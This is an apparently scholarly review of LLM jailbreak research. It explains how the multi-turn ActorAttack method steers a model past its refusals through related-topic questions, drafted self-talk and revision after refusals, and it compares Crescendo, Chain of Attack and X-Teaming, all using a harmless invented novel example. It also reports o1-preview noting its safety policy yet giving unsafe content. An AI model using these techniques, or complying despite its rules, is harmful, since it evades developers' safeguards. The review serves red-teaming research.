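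### Whether models attack themselves better than they attack others

To test for an advantage in attacking oneself, a researcher can have two models each write attacks on both. Suppose that model A writes better attacks in general and model B is easier to break. Any single comparison between the four pairings would mix these differences with self-knowledge. The researcher can avoid this by calculating

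$$(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})$$

where $S_{AB}$ is A's success rate against B, and so on. Each model appears once as attacker and once as victim on both sides of the minus sign, so general skill and general weakness cancel, provided that their effects simply add up. A positive result would mean that the models do better against themselves than their skill and weakness alone predict.

Perel (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*, used this design with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Each model wrote 80 attacks on itself and 80 on the other. Self-written and cross-written attacks were equally successful, with 57 of 160 succeeding (35.6%) for each kind. This result shows no advantage for self-written attacks, but with so few trials the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a modest advantage could easily go undetected.

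Perel nevertheless argues that a model knows its own language best, because self-written attacks did better for two of the four attack types, role-play and fictional or otherwise innocent framing. Each type had only 40 self-written and 40 cross-written trials, so a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could be chance, and Perel reports no significance test. Self-written and cross-written attacks also succeeded equally often overall, so cross-written attacks must have done better on the other two types combined, plain harmful requests and requests in disguised text. Plain requests almost never worked, so nearly all of that advantage must have come from disguised text. Gemini resisted every disguised request, so it must have written better disguised attacks on GPT-4o mini than GPT-4o mini wrote on itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model knows its own weaknesses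 best.

Perel does not report how often models refused to write an attack. Models might be less willing to attack themselves than to attack a rival, in which case an equal success rate could hide better self-knowledge. Reporting success separately for the attacks that models did write would help, though it wouldn't show which of them were deliberately weak.

In the medical benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more vulnerable to another Claude session than to GPT-4o-mini, but this may not reflect an advantage of self-attack. At turn two, it gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of the Claude attacker's messages and 28.3% of GPT-4o-mini's. The real gap was probably a little wider, because 37 of the 466 Claude messages were refusals. If the victim answered all of those safely, about 54% of the genuine attacks worked. But Claude is the stronger model, and about half of GPT-4o-mini's messages at that turn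 did little more than restate the question. Sheoran and Hao report no test of Claude attacking GPT-4.1-mini, the benchmark's other victim, so the gap could mean that Claude writes better attacks against any model.

### "Self-jailbreaking" without self-knowledge

In *Break Me If You Can*, Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) claim that a model can guide its own compromise, which they call self-jailbreaking. The target model produces the material that the attack builds on, without a separate attacker model, and a search program selects the next question. Across eleven models, the average success rate was 94.7% on AdvBench and 94.4% on HarmBench, with about eight model calls per success. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 61.4% and 68.7%. Two people checked 120 replies that the automated judges had counted as successes and confirmed that 94.2% were harmful.

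The attack clearly works, but "guide" is the wrong word for the target's role, because the program holds the harmful goal and steers the conversation towards it. The target doesn't have to know which approach will get past its refusals, or even that it is under attack, and the attack can go ahead when the target declines to supply the opening material. Kulshreshtha and colleagues argue that the target already has the knowledge needed to compromise it, but that knowledge is about harmful subjects rather than gaps in the model's own defences.

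Their main experiments also don't test whether the material has to come from the target. If a different model could supply it with equal success, "self" would describe a convenience of the method and no special property of the target. The same doubt applies to the ActorAttack tests in which GPT-4o was both attacker and victim. (The term has another meaning too. Yong and Bach, in a 2025 paper, use "self-jailbreaking" for models that, after harmless training in reasoning, start to talk themselves into answering harmful requests.)

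### Training models to find their own failures

The experiments so far tested models not trained for self-diagnosis. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models to be consistent with their descriptions of themselves. For example, a model might state that it would refuse one request but not another, and the developer would reward it if its behaviour matched. Pres and colleagues argue that a model that can accurately identify its failures can also help correct them.

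One version of the proposal is self-red-teaming. The developer gives the model a rule and asks for an input that would make it break that rule. The model writes an attack, and the same model then answers the attack in a separate exchange. The score is

$$\phi = \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer breaks the rule}] - 1$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the answer breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. A successful attack therefore scores 0 and a failed one scores −1, so the average score is the success rate minus one. The developer can later add the successful attacks to the model's safety training.

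Because the attacker and the victim are the same model, training on this objective can raise the score either by making the model write better attacks or by making it easier to break. Pres and colleagues recognise that solutions can satisfy a consistency score without being useful, and they recommend combining such scores with ordinary training objectives. For this score, a developer would probably also want to freeze a copy of the model as the victim while the attacker learns.

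The score also doesn't measure self-knowledge, because a generic attack that would work on any chatbot gets full marks. To reward knowledge of a model's own weaknesses, the developer could subtract the attack's success rate against other models from the score, though this would discard many attacks that a red team would want to find.

Pres and colleagues propose a formal objective for self-red-teaming but do not test it experimentally. Other researchers have tested parts of the wider proposal, such as training for self-prediction, with mixed results.

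Of the methods tested, the closest to self-red-teaming is Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One model alternates between an attacker role, in which it rewrites a request to make it harder to handle correctly, and a defender role, in which it answers the rewritten request. Neither role sees the other's reasoning. A separate model scores the exchange, and training rewards the attacker when the answer is harmful and the defender when it is safe. Some of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

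Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this game, the defender would be safe against every attack if training reached an equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In this version, a refusal scores zero, a harmful answer scores below zero, and the attacker tries to make the defender's score as low as possible. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, which contradicts equilibrium. The guarantee depends on how accurately the scoring model identifies harm, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

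Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The attacks were 17.8% more varied than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. For models that already had safety training, the method reduced attack success by up to 95% on individual tests. Finding attacks on itself can therefore be useful training for a model. But they trained each model to produce and resist attacks, and never asked it to describe its weaknesses. Their main comparisons are with models trained in only one of the two roles, which don't show whether attacks work better on the model that wrote them than on others.

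OpenAI's GPT-Red is evidence that an attacker doesn't need to share the target's weights. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a variety of other models so that it would learn to probe each one for weaknesses, not just memorise the quirks of one. It found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded against models that were absent from its training. Most of these attacks were prompt injections, the indirect kind of attack in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

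GPT-Red can try an attack on the victim, see what happens and revise it. Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only attacker to compare revising attacks this way with making independent attempts, with the same number of queries to the victim. Revision succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of queries. An attacker can thus learn a good deal about a victim's weaknesses by trial and error, so a fair test of self-knowledge would have to give self-attackers and outside attackers the same number of tries, or none.

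## How ActorAttack builds a conversation from related people and things

Unlike GPT-Red, ActorAttack can draft a whole conversation before it contacts the victim, using only the attacker's general knowledge of the subject. The attacker model first lists people and things connected with the forbidden subject. Ren and colleagues call these actors. The model then picks one and writes a series of questions that starts with that actor and moves towards the subject.

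As a harmless example, suppose a bookshop runs an AI assistant and tells it never to reveal the ending of *The Heron Lamp*, an invented mystery novel about the murder of a shipowner. The killer is the housekeeper, who is really the shipowner's lost sister living under another name. The assistant can identify the killer because its training data included plenty of writing about the book. When a customer asks who did it, the assistant declines to answer because of the shop's instruction, which stands in for safety training in this example.

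### Actor-network theory and the six types of actor

Ren and colleagues take the idea of an actor from actor-network theory, an approach to sociology that Bruno Latour, Michel Callon, John Law and others developed in the 1980s, at first to study how scientists and engineers work. Its best-known claim is that objects as well as people shape what happens in a society. Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, counts machines, animals, texts, money and buildings among the parts of the networks that make up a society. He gives the example of a lecture, where the overhead projector helps to define the relationship between lecturer and students because it amplifies what the lecturer says and gives the students little chance to answer back. Latour (1997), in *On actor-network theory*, defines an actor as anything that acts, or that others treat as the source of an action, whether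 or not it is human or has intentions.

Ren and colleagues apply this to harmful content. They argue that different actors contribute to such content at different stages, and they sort the actors into six types: creation, execution, distribution, reception, facilitation and regulation. Creation actors originate or inspire an idea, and distribution actors help it spread. Each type can include people, such as historical figures, and things, such as books, news media and social movements.

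For *The Heron Lamp*, the attacker might list these actors:

| Type | Actor | What a question about it could bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The author, who got the idea from a report about a woman with a false name | Someone in the book is not who they claim to be |
| Execution | The stage cast, in which one performer plays both the housekeeper and the lost sister | Two of the characters may be the same person |
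| Distribution | The publisher, which dropped a family tree from later printings | The solution involves a relative |
| Reception | Reviewers, who complained that the detective never questions the staff | The killer works in the house |
| Facilitation | An archive where the author read about children who went missing | A lost child matters to the plot |
| Regulation | The play's age rating, which mentions violence between siblings | The killer is the victim's brother or sister |

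A reader could ask any of these questions out of ordinary curiosity, and no single answer reveals the ending. Together, the answers about the author, publisher, reviewers and cast are enough to work it out.

### From a subject to a set of clues

The attacker arranges its actors in a tree whose root is the forbidden subject, $x$. The first layer below the root holds the six types of actor, and the second holds named actors. Ren and colleagues write the tree as a graph $\mathcal{G} = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes and $E$ is the set of links between them. Each link represents a relation between an actor and the subject.

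There are two versions of the tree. The conceptual one, $\mathcal{G}_{concept}$, contains only descriptions of the six types and is the same for every subject. The attacker, a language model with parameters $\theta$, uses it to produce a specific tree for the subject at hand:

$$\mathcal{G}_{inst} \sim p(x, \mathcal{G}_{concept}; \theta)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the left side is sampled from the distribution on the right. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same subject can produce a different tree each time. Ren and colleagues set the attacker's temperature to 1, which keeps its output varied, and the victim's to 0, which makes its replies as repeatable as possible.

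The specific tree supplies a set of clues:

$$C = [c_1, \ldots, c_n], \qquad C \sim \mathcal{G}_{inst}$$

A clue consists of an actor and its relation to the subject. In the example, one clue is the stage cast and the fact that one performer plays two of the characters. The attacker needs the relation to know which way to steer the conversation.

### From a clue to a conversation

The attacker next plans a route from the clue to the subject. The plan is a chain of steps $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, which the attacker generates one at a time:

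$$z_j \sim p(z_j \mid x, c_i, z_1, \ldots, z_{j-1}; \theta)$$

Each step is a topic rather than a question, and it depends on the subject, the chosen clue and the earlier steps. In a conversation that starts from the stage cast, the steps could be the production in general, the size of the company, the characters who share a performer, the director's reason for pairing them, and what the audience learns from the pairing in the last act.

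To turn the plan into questions, the attacker holds the conversation with itself. It writes a first question, then the answer it expects from the victim, then a second question that follows on from that answer, and so on. Ren and colleagues call this self-talk. If $s = [x, c_i, z_1, \ldots, z_n]$ stands for everything the attacker has prepared so far, the questions $q_j$ and the imagined replies $r_j$ are

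$$q_j \sim p(q_j \mid s, q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_{j-1}, r_{j-1}; \theta)$$

$$r_j \sim p(r_j \mid s, q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_{j-1}, r_{j-1}, q_j; \theta)$$

For the stage cast, the attacker might ask how many performers there are and then answer, in the assistant's place, that six performers play nine parts. It can then naturally ask which parts the same performer plays.

The second formula shows a limit of self-talk as a forecast. The imagined reply depends on $s$, which includes the forbidden subject and the plan for reaching it. A real victim with parameters $\phi$ would produce its reply from the conversation alone:

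$$r_j \sim p(r_j \mid q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_{j-1}, r_{j-1}, q_j; \phi)$$

The imagined victim is therefore usually a different model from the real one, and unlike the real one, it is given the attacker's aim. It can bring up the shared parts at the right moment, while the bookshop's assistant may answer the question about the company's size with only a number. As a result, the draft may run more smoothly than the real conversation would.

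The attacker puts the drafted questions to the victim one by one, replacing the imagined answers with the victim's real ones. Each actor gets a fresh conversation. By default, Ren and colleagues use three actors per harmful request and at most five questions per actor. In their algorithm, the judge scores the last reply of each conversation against the original request, and the attack stops once a reply gets the top score of 5.

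Under these rules, the attack in the example succeeds only if the last answer in one of the conversations reveals the ending. The assistant can't combine what it wrote about the publisher with what it wrote about the cast, because those are separate conversations. A customer could read both and work out the killer, but the judge would not count that. Each plan therefore has to lead from its actor to the subject, with the earlier answers preparing for the last one.

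### Revising the draft during the conversation

The attacker can send its drafted questions unchanged or revise them as the replies come in. If it revises them, another model checks each reply for two kinds of failure.

One problem is that the victim may lack the information to answer. For example, the training data for the bookshop's assistant may not have mentioned the stage version of *The Heron Lamp*. The attacker then abandons that conversation and starts again with another actor, such as the publisher. Ren and colleagues observed that this usually happens at the first question, so the attacker wastes little effort.

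The other failure is a refusal. The attacker then withdraws the question, revises it in light of the victim's replies, and tries again.

In both failures, self-talk wrongly predicted either what the victim knows or what it will answer. Revision also makes the attack specific to one model. The attacker writes the first draft without using the victim's responses and can send it to any number of models, but then revises the conversation in response to one model's refusals. Ren and colleagues contrast their natural questions with attacks that deliberately modify a harmful request. That contrast is less clear when the attacker has changed a question because the victim refused it.

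Other researchers run the method with different settings. *MT-JailBench* (2026) has the attacker revise each drafted question using the victim's replies, and switch to a new actor if the last turn fails. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) also allows revision but uses only one actor. Results for "ActorAttack" in different papers may therefore reflect quite different numbers of attempts.

### How much the theory contributes

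Ren and colleagues describe their method as both inspired by actor-network theory and grounded in it. "Inspired" is more accurate, because the attack takes very little from the theory beyond a list of six types and a reminder to include things as well as people.

Latour was sceptical about this kind of borrowing. In a dialogue in *Reassembling the Social* (Latour, 2005), a student complains of having trouble applying actor-network theory to a company, and the professor replies, "No wonder! It isn't applicable to anything". The professor adds that any social theory could show that people and things form a network, and that actor-network theory mostly offers advice on how not to study something. If the people in a company mix up machines, psychology and politics in one sentence, the researcher should follow the links they make instead of starting by sorting everything into categories.

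ActorAttack begins with categories and uses a fixed tree, with the subject at the top, the types below it and no links between actors. Latour describes a network as having no preset order and no top or bottom. An actor-network study of *The Heron Lamp* might examine how the author, printers, critics and bookshops together made it a bestseller, and what would have happened if one had dropped out. ActorAttack doesn't require this analysis, because it needs only a topic that leads to the ending.

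The theory also counts an actor as important if it affects what happens, whereas the attack needs actors whose connection to the subject the victim model has learned enough about. The book could not exist without its printer, but the printer would be a poor starting point for a conversation about the plot. An obscure critic who summarised the whole story would be a very good starting point, even if the review had no effect on sales.

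The checklist may still be useful, because a model asked for people connected with a subject might leave out archives and age ratings, and the six types prompt it to look further. But a plain request for related people, organisations, texts and rules might work just as well. Ren and colleagues found that every type of actor led to some successes, which shows that the types are usable but not that they are better than another list. A researcher could test this by replacing the six types with six categories from a different source, or with none, while keeping the number of actors and questions the same.

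The six actor types have little chance to affect the attack in its standard set-up, which uses three actors per request and so can draw on at most three types. The version in *Not All Turns Matter* can draw on only one. *MT-JailBench* explains how the attack finds and uses its actors without mentioning the theory or the types.

An experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that the theory isn't the main source of the method's success. In attacks on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, they varied the number of actors and, separately, removed the chain of planned steps. Using more actors raised the success rate, but the gains levelled off. Removing the chain lowered the success rate substantially on all three models, and they conclude that the chain contributes more than the variety of actors. The chain is an ordinary plan for getting from one topic to another and doesn't draw on the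 theory. The gain from extra actors only weakly supports the theory, since each extra actor also gives the attacker another attempt.

### Personas, scenarios and three other multi-turn attacks

Despite its name, ActorAttack differs from role-play, in which the user tells the victim to take on a persona, such as the novel's detective. In a scenario attack, the user invents a situation in which the forbidden answer would be acceptable. A user can also claim an identity or a purpose, such as being a student with an essay to write. ActorAttack is meant to need none of these. The assistant remains a bookshop assistant, and the questions are about a stage cast that really exists within the example.

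Ren and colleagues divide most earlier multi-turn attacks into those that rely on role-play or invented scenarios, such as Chain of Attack, and those that rely on fixed templates and human-written examples, such as Crescendo. They argue that both kinds produce conversations that are too similar. The designers' own descriptions of Chain of Attack and Crescendo suggest that personas are not the main difference between them.

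*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presents Crescendo, an attack that begins with a general question about the subject and escalates in small steps. Each step refers to something the victim model has just written. With the novel, the attacker might ask about the book's themes, then ask for more on the second theme the model listed, then ask which character best illustrates it. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They also argue that models tend to follow patterns and give extra weight to recent text, especially text the models produced themselves.

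Crescendo's designers describe all of its inputs as harmless and readable, so it has no more need of a persona than ActorAttack does. The important difference is where the next question comes from. A Crescendo attacker has to wait for each reply, because the next question refers to it. An ActorAttack attacker can write all its questions in advance. (An attacker model may still add a purpose of its own accord. In samples that Ren and colleagues print from their tests of Crescendo, the attacker claims to be working on a college project.)

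Chain of Attack, which Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, introduced, also starts from a draft. The attacker model writes several candidate chains of questions and selects the best as a seed. It then puts the questions to the victim and measures after each reply whether the conversation is getting closer to its goal. The measure is semantic similarity, a score for how close two texts are in meaning. If $O$ is the harmful request and $r_t$ the victim's reply at turn $t$, the score is

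$$S(t) = \mathrm{SEM}(O, r_t)$$

The attacker also sends the same question without the earlier conversation and scores that reply as $S'(t)$. If $S(t)$ is higher than both $S(t-1)$ and $S'(t)$, the conversation has moved closer to the request and the earlier turns are helping, so the attacker moves on to the next turn. If $S(t)$ is lower than both, the attacker goes back a turn. Otherwise it writes a new question for the same turn. A reply about the design of the book's cover would probably score low against a request for the killer's name, so the attacker would go back a turn or write a new question.

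Yang and colleagues introduce Chain of Attack with an example in which the user claims a role and a purpose. The procedure doesn't require this, and the user, not the victim model, takes on the role. Ren and colleagues describe Chain of Attack as a role-play or scenario method, which is accurate for that example but less accurate for the design.

X-Teaming, a 2025 method by Rahman and colleagues, is the clearest contrast. It divides the attacker's work among several models, which plan the attack, improve the questions and check the results. According to *MT-JailBench*, one model generates a strategy with a persona, a context, an approach and a plan for each turn. The plan supplies the first question, and later questions also depend on the conversation so far. When a question needs improving, the attacker revises it using written feedback. If the attack fails after the last turn, X-Teaming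 starts again with a new strategy, much as ActorAttack does with a new actor.

| Method | Where the conversation starts | What guides the next question | Persona or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | A person or thing linked to the subject | A draft, with optional revision | Not required |
| Crescendo | A general question related to the subject | The victim's last reply | Not required |
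| Chain of Attack | The first question of a seed chain | Whether replies are getting closer to the request | Not required, though the introductory example has a user with a claimed role |
| X-Teaming | The first step of a generated plan | The plan and the conversation so far | Part of the strategy |

Li and colleagues leave personas out of their main categories. They classify attacks by how the attacker organises the harmful aim over the conversation, and all four methods fall into the same two broad groups. In the first, the attacker uses earlier turns to change how the victim interprets later ones. In the second, the attacker plans or adjusts a strategy during the conversation.

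Ren and colleagues' claim that ActorAttack avoids personas and scenarios is about its design, so a particular conversation could still contain them. The language model that writes the attack questions might mention an essay deadline to make a question sound more natural, as the Crescendo attacker did. Counting such additions in the transcripts would show how often ActorAttack relies on related questions alone.

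### Whose knowledge the attack uses

The formulas for the tree, the plan and the self-talk all contain $\theta$, the attacker's parameters. The victim's parameters play no part until the real conversation begins. The attacker needs ordinary knowledge of the world, such as the fact that *The Heron Lamp* has an author, a publisher, reviewers and a stage cast, and how each is connected with the plot.

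The questions work only if the victim model's knowledge matches the attacker's. Ren and colleagues assume that it usually does, because developers train language models on similar data. They suggest that different models will therefore answer the same question similarly, which is why the attacker can answer in place of a victim it has never queried.

An attacker model that could predict all of the victim's answers correctly, including the last, would already have the information it was asking for. The more accurate the self-talk, the less the attacker can learn from the victim. This doesn't matter to a red team, which is testing whether the victim will refuse and doesn't need the content. Someone who wanted the content would gain most when the attacker model knows the outline of a subject and the victim knows the details.

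The attacker and victim models may also know different things. The victim may not recognise an actor, which the optional revision is designed to catch. The attacker may also invent an actor or a relation, and the algorithm doesn't check that the entries in the tree are real. If the attacker makes up a critic, the assistant might reply that it has never heard of that person. It might also make up a review to match, and the conversation could end with a confident account of the wrong killer.

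In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker against every victim model. The links in successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3 models therefore came from GPT-4o, and only the attacks on GPT-4o itself used the victim's own associations.

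## What the authors' own experiments found

In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o attack six models from 2023 and 2024 with requests from HarmBench. They used the default settings of three actors and at most five questions each. GPT-4o also judged the results, and only the top score of 5 counted as a success. Success rates ranged from 60.0% on OpenAI's o1-preview to 85.5% on Llama 3 70B. These rates reflect safety training as it was in 2024, and none of the six models is close to today's best.

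Ren and colleagues tested the attack only in English and only with text, and they list both as limits. Language matters for this attack in particular because a model may link different people and things to a subject in different languages. They also acknowledge that others could misuse an automated attack. They planned to tell the major developers about the results before publication, and they used the method's output to train a model to refuse such conversations.

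### Success rates on six models

*Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, compares ActorAttack with five single-turn attacks. The most successful of the five was CodeAttack, which disguises the harmful request as code to complete. The table also lists the questions GPT-4o drafted in advance separately from the full attack, in which GPT-4o revises them during the conversation.

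| Victim | CodeAttack | ActorAttack, draft only | ActorAttack, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5% | 54.5% | 66.5% (78.5% in the 2025 version) |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.0% | 75.0% | 85.5% |
| o1-preview | – | – | 60.0% |

Only Claude's full-attack rate changed between the versions. With the later figure, the average over all six models is 77.7%. For Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that starts from a general question and escalates, the 2025 version gives an average of 49.3% in its table but 45.0% in its text, so ActorAttack is ahead by about 28 or 33 points.

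The other four single-turn attacks averaged between 12.5% and 27.5%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them got above 6.5%.

All the ActorAttack rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a set of 200 requests. For a sample that size, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o in the draft-only column is far larger than that, but the order of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B could easily be due to chance. Differences in set-up can matter more than sampling error. *MT-JailBench* measured 64.8% on GPT-4o with the attack's original settings, 20 points below the rate in the table.

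### What the extra attempts contribute

Each request gets up to three conversations, so these are ASR@3 figures. If the attempts at each request are independent, a rate of 84.5% on GPT-4o means the single-conversation rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 84.5%.

Ren and colleagues also scored each conversation and found that most got a 5, so the attack evidently doesn't depend on one lucky conversation in three.

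They then varied the number of actors on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping the best score for each request. The share of requests that scored a 5 rose as they added actors, and they concluded that diverse starting points lead to better attacks. But each extra actor also adds another attempt. The 2025 version has the same problem when it compares single types of actor with combinations of types. A fairer test would compare three conversations about different actors with three about the same actor.

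These smaller experiments used 50 HarmBench requests, which Ren and colleagues checked by hand for near-duplicates. With that sample size, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points for a rate of 80%, and larger for rates closer to 50%.

### What revision adds

In the 2025 version of the paper, revising the questions raised the average attack success rate, excluding o1-preview, from 72.7% to 81.2%. Most of the success therefore comes from questions that GPT-4o wrote before any contact with the victim model.

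In the 2024 figures, revision added only 4 points on each of the two GPT models, but between 10 and 12 on Claude and the two Llama models. A ceiling effect can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B started from almost the same rate (74.5% and 75.0%) and the Llama model gained more than twice as much.

GPT-4o's imagined replies may be closer to what another OpenAI model would write, which would leave less to correct. Or attacks on GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the set, may have failed more often because its answers were too thin to score a 5. Revision responds to refusals and to gaps in the victim's knowledge, so it wouldn't help with a reply that is cooperative but vague. Checking the transcripts for why each attack failed would settle which explanation is right.

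Revision also lets the attacker rewrite a refused question several times. Some of the 8.5-point gain may come from these extra tries and some from using what the victim wrote. A researcher could separate the two effects by allowing the same number of rewrites without showing the attacker the victim's replies.

### Queries and diversity compared with Crescendo

According to the 2025 version, ActorAttack used 8.7 queries on average and Crescendo used 11.8. This difference would be expected, since ActorAttack does much of its exploring in self-talk.

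To measure diversity, Ren and colleagues ran each attack three times on the same request. They converted every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared questions from the same turn in different runs. If $P$ is the set of such pairs and $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of two questions, the diversity is

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\cos(e_a, e_b)$$

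The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so three runs with identical questions would score 0. ActorAttack scored higher than Crescendo on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every query budget compared, and also succeeded more often.

Ren and colleagues attribute Crescendo's lower diversity to the fixed, human-written examples in its attacker's instructions. That is plausible, but ActorAttack also has a fairly trivial advantage on this measure. A question about a novelist and one about a printing firm will have different embeddings because they name different things, even if both conversations take the same route to the same answer. The score shows that the questions vary in subject, but to learn whether they expose different weaknesses, a researcher would need to check whether fixing one successful conversation, for example by training the victim to refuse it, leaves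 the others working.

### Safety classifiers and the judge

Ren and colleagues also ran the attack questions through Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. They compared the original harmful requests, Crescendo's questions and ActorAttack's questions. ActorAttack's questions got much lower scores than the others in attacks on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second classifier, MD-Judge, also gave ActorAttack's questions the lowest scores.

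They interpret this as evidence that the attack hides its intent. But an accurate classifier should also give roughly these low scores, because a question about who founded an organisation is harmless. The classifiers rated the attacker's side of the conversation, while the harmful content is in the victim's replies. The result is a good argument against relying on a filter that screens only what users type, but it doesn't show how well a filter would do if it read the replies too.

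The success rates similarly depend on GPT-4o as judge. Counting only scores of 5 sets a strict threshold for detail, but a detailed reply on a sensitive subject may still not provide what was requested.

In one of the conversations that Ren and colleagues print, the original request was for an essay on the benefits of racial discrimination. GPT-4o explains how supporters of segregation laws in the American South defended them, and it attributes those defences to racism and pseudo-science. Much of the text could appear in a history textbook. A judge that accepted it as an essay in favour of discrimination would be counting detail about the subject as fulfilling the request. This matters less for requests for technical instructions, because correct instructions are equally useful however they are framed.

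GPT-4o was also one of the victim models, so it scored its own answers. If it tends to rate its own style of answer as more complete, the measured attack success rate against it will be too high compared with the other models.

### The o1-preview case

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 as its first model trained to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes teaching the model OpenAI's safety rules and how to reason about them in context. In OpenAI's tests, o1-preview gave unsafe replies to 6.6% of jailbreaks and other difficult harmful prompts, compared with 28.6% for GPT-4o.

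ActorAttack's success rate fell much less, from 84.5% to 60.0%, a 29% reduction. Part of the difference arises because the attacker had three chances, which makes the improvement look smaller. If the conversations were independent, the success rate for a single one would have fallen from about 46% to 26%, a 43% reduction. The prompts and scoring also differ between the two sets of tests. Even so, the new training seems to have protected o1-preview less well against this attack than against the ones OpenAI used.

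In some conversations, o1-preview recognised the harmful intent and refused. In others, it identified the intent and noted in its reasoning that it should follow the safety policies, but still gave unsafe content. Ren and colleagues print two examples, one about an explosive device and one about an illegal gun purchase, and interpret them as showing a conflict between the model's goals of being helpful and being safe.

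Two examples can't show how common this is. The evidence is also indirect, because OpenAI showed users a model-written summary of the model's reasoning, not the reasoning itself. A sentence about policy in the summary that Ren and colleagues read may compress a longer passage in which the model worked out why the policy didn't apply.

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling individual sentences of reasoning, makes that distinction. It has one category for sentences in which a model finds a relevant rule, another for sentences in which it argues that the rule doesn't apply to the request, and a further one for sentences that note a risk without deciding what to do about it. The printed o1-preview examples clearly contain the first kind. Checking whether the second kind followed would show whether the model argued that the rule didn't apply or just ignored it.

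Experiments on other models suggest that such reasoning affects the outcome. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models, whose full reasoning is visible. When they fixed a piece of reasoning and had the model answer from there, its decision to refuse or comply varied much less. In models trained to imitate a stronger model's output, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could fully determine the decision. If o1-preview works similarly, something in its reasoning other than the mention of the policy led it to answer.

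The case shows that o1-preview could recognise a harmful aim spread over several turns, at least some of the time. Like the small models that recognised disguised jailbreaks but complied anyway, it had the information it needed to refuse. But that information was about the user's request. To know its own vulnerability, the model would also have had to foresee that it would answer despite the policy, and nothing in the examples suggests that it foresaw this.

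A simpler explanation for o1-preview's lower rate is that it was more capable than the model attacking it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested four other attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4o attacking o1-preview is such a pair. A stronger attacker might have succeeded more often, whether or not o1-preview reasoned about safety.

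### Whether GPT-4o attacked itself better than it attacked others

GPT-4o was the only model in the main experiments that attacked itself, and its unrevised questions succeeded more often against itself (80.5%) than against any other victim. This is the only result in the paper that looks like evidence for the title. After revision, however, the questions succeeded slightly more often against Llama 3 70B than against GPT-4o.

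Another, simpler explanation for the draft-only result is that GPT-4o was easy to break. CodeAttack can help test this because it uses a human-written template and needs no knowledge of the victim model. GPT-4o was also the most vulnerable model to CodeAttack, and the five victims ranked in almost the same order under both attacks. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 15.9 points above the average of the other four models under CodeAttack, compared with 12.5 points under its own drafts.

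GPT-4o's lead shrank a little when it wrote the attack, whereas a special insight into its own weaknesses should have made the lead grow. Differences naturally narrow as rates approach 100%. In log-odds, which allow for this, the two leads are about equal, at 0.68 and 0.64. The comparison is rough because CodeAttack may exploit a different weakness, but it removes most of the reason to treat the 80.5% as evidence of self-knowledge.

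The effect of revision provides another rough check on self-prediction. When GPT-4o was also the victim, it was predicting its own replies during self-talk. If it predicted them well, revision would have little to correct, and revision added only 4 points on GPT-4o. But it also added 4 points on GPT-3.5, so whatever made the drafts fit GPT-4o well was not specific to that model.

Neither check can replace an experiment in which models attack both themselves and each other, as Perel's two models did. Panfilov and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of this kind, with 22 attackers and 29 targets. They also retrained the attackers beforehand not to refuse, which avoids a problem that spoiled several of the self-attack experiments described earlier.

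Panfilov and colleagues studied capability, but data like theirs could also test self-knowledge. For each target, they fitted a curve that predicts the success rate from the capability gap between attacker and target. When a model attacks itself, the gap is close to zero, and the curve gives the success rate expected of any attacker of that strength. If self-attacks consistently succeeded more often than their curves predict, that would be evidence that models have an advantage against themselves. The retraining complicates this test because the retrained attacker is not quite the same model as the target.

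### Shared weaknesses

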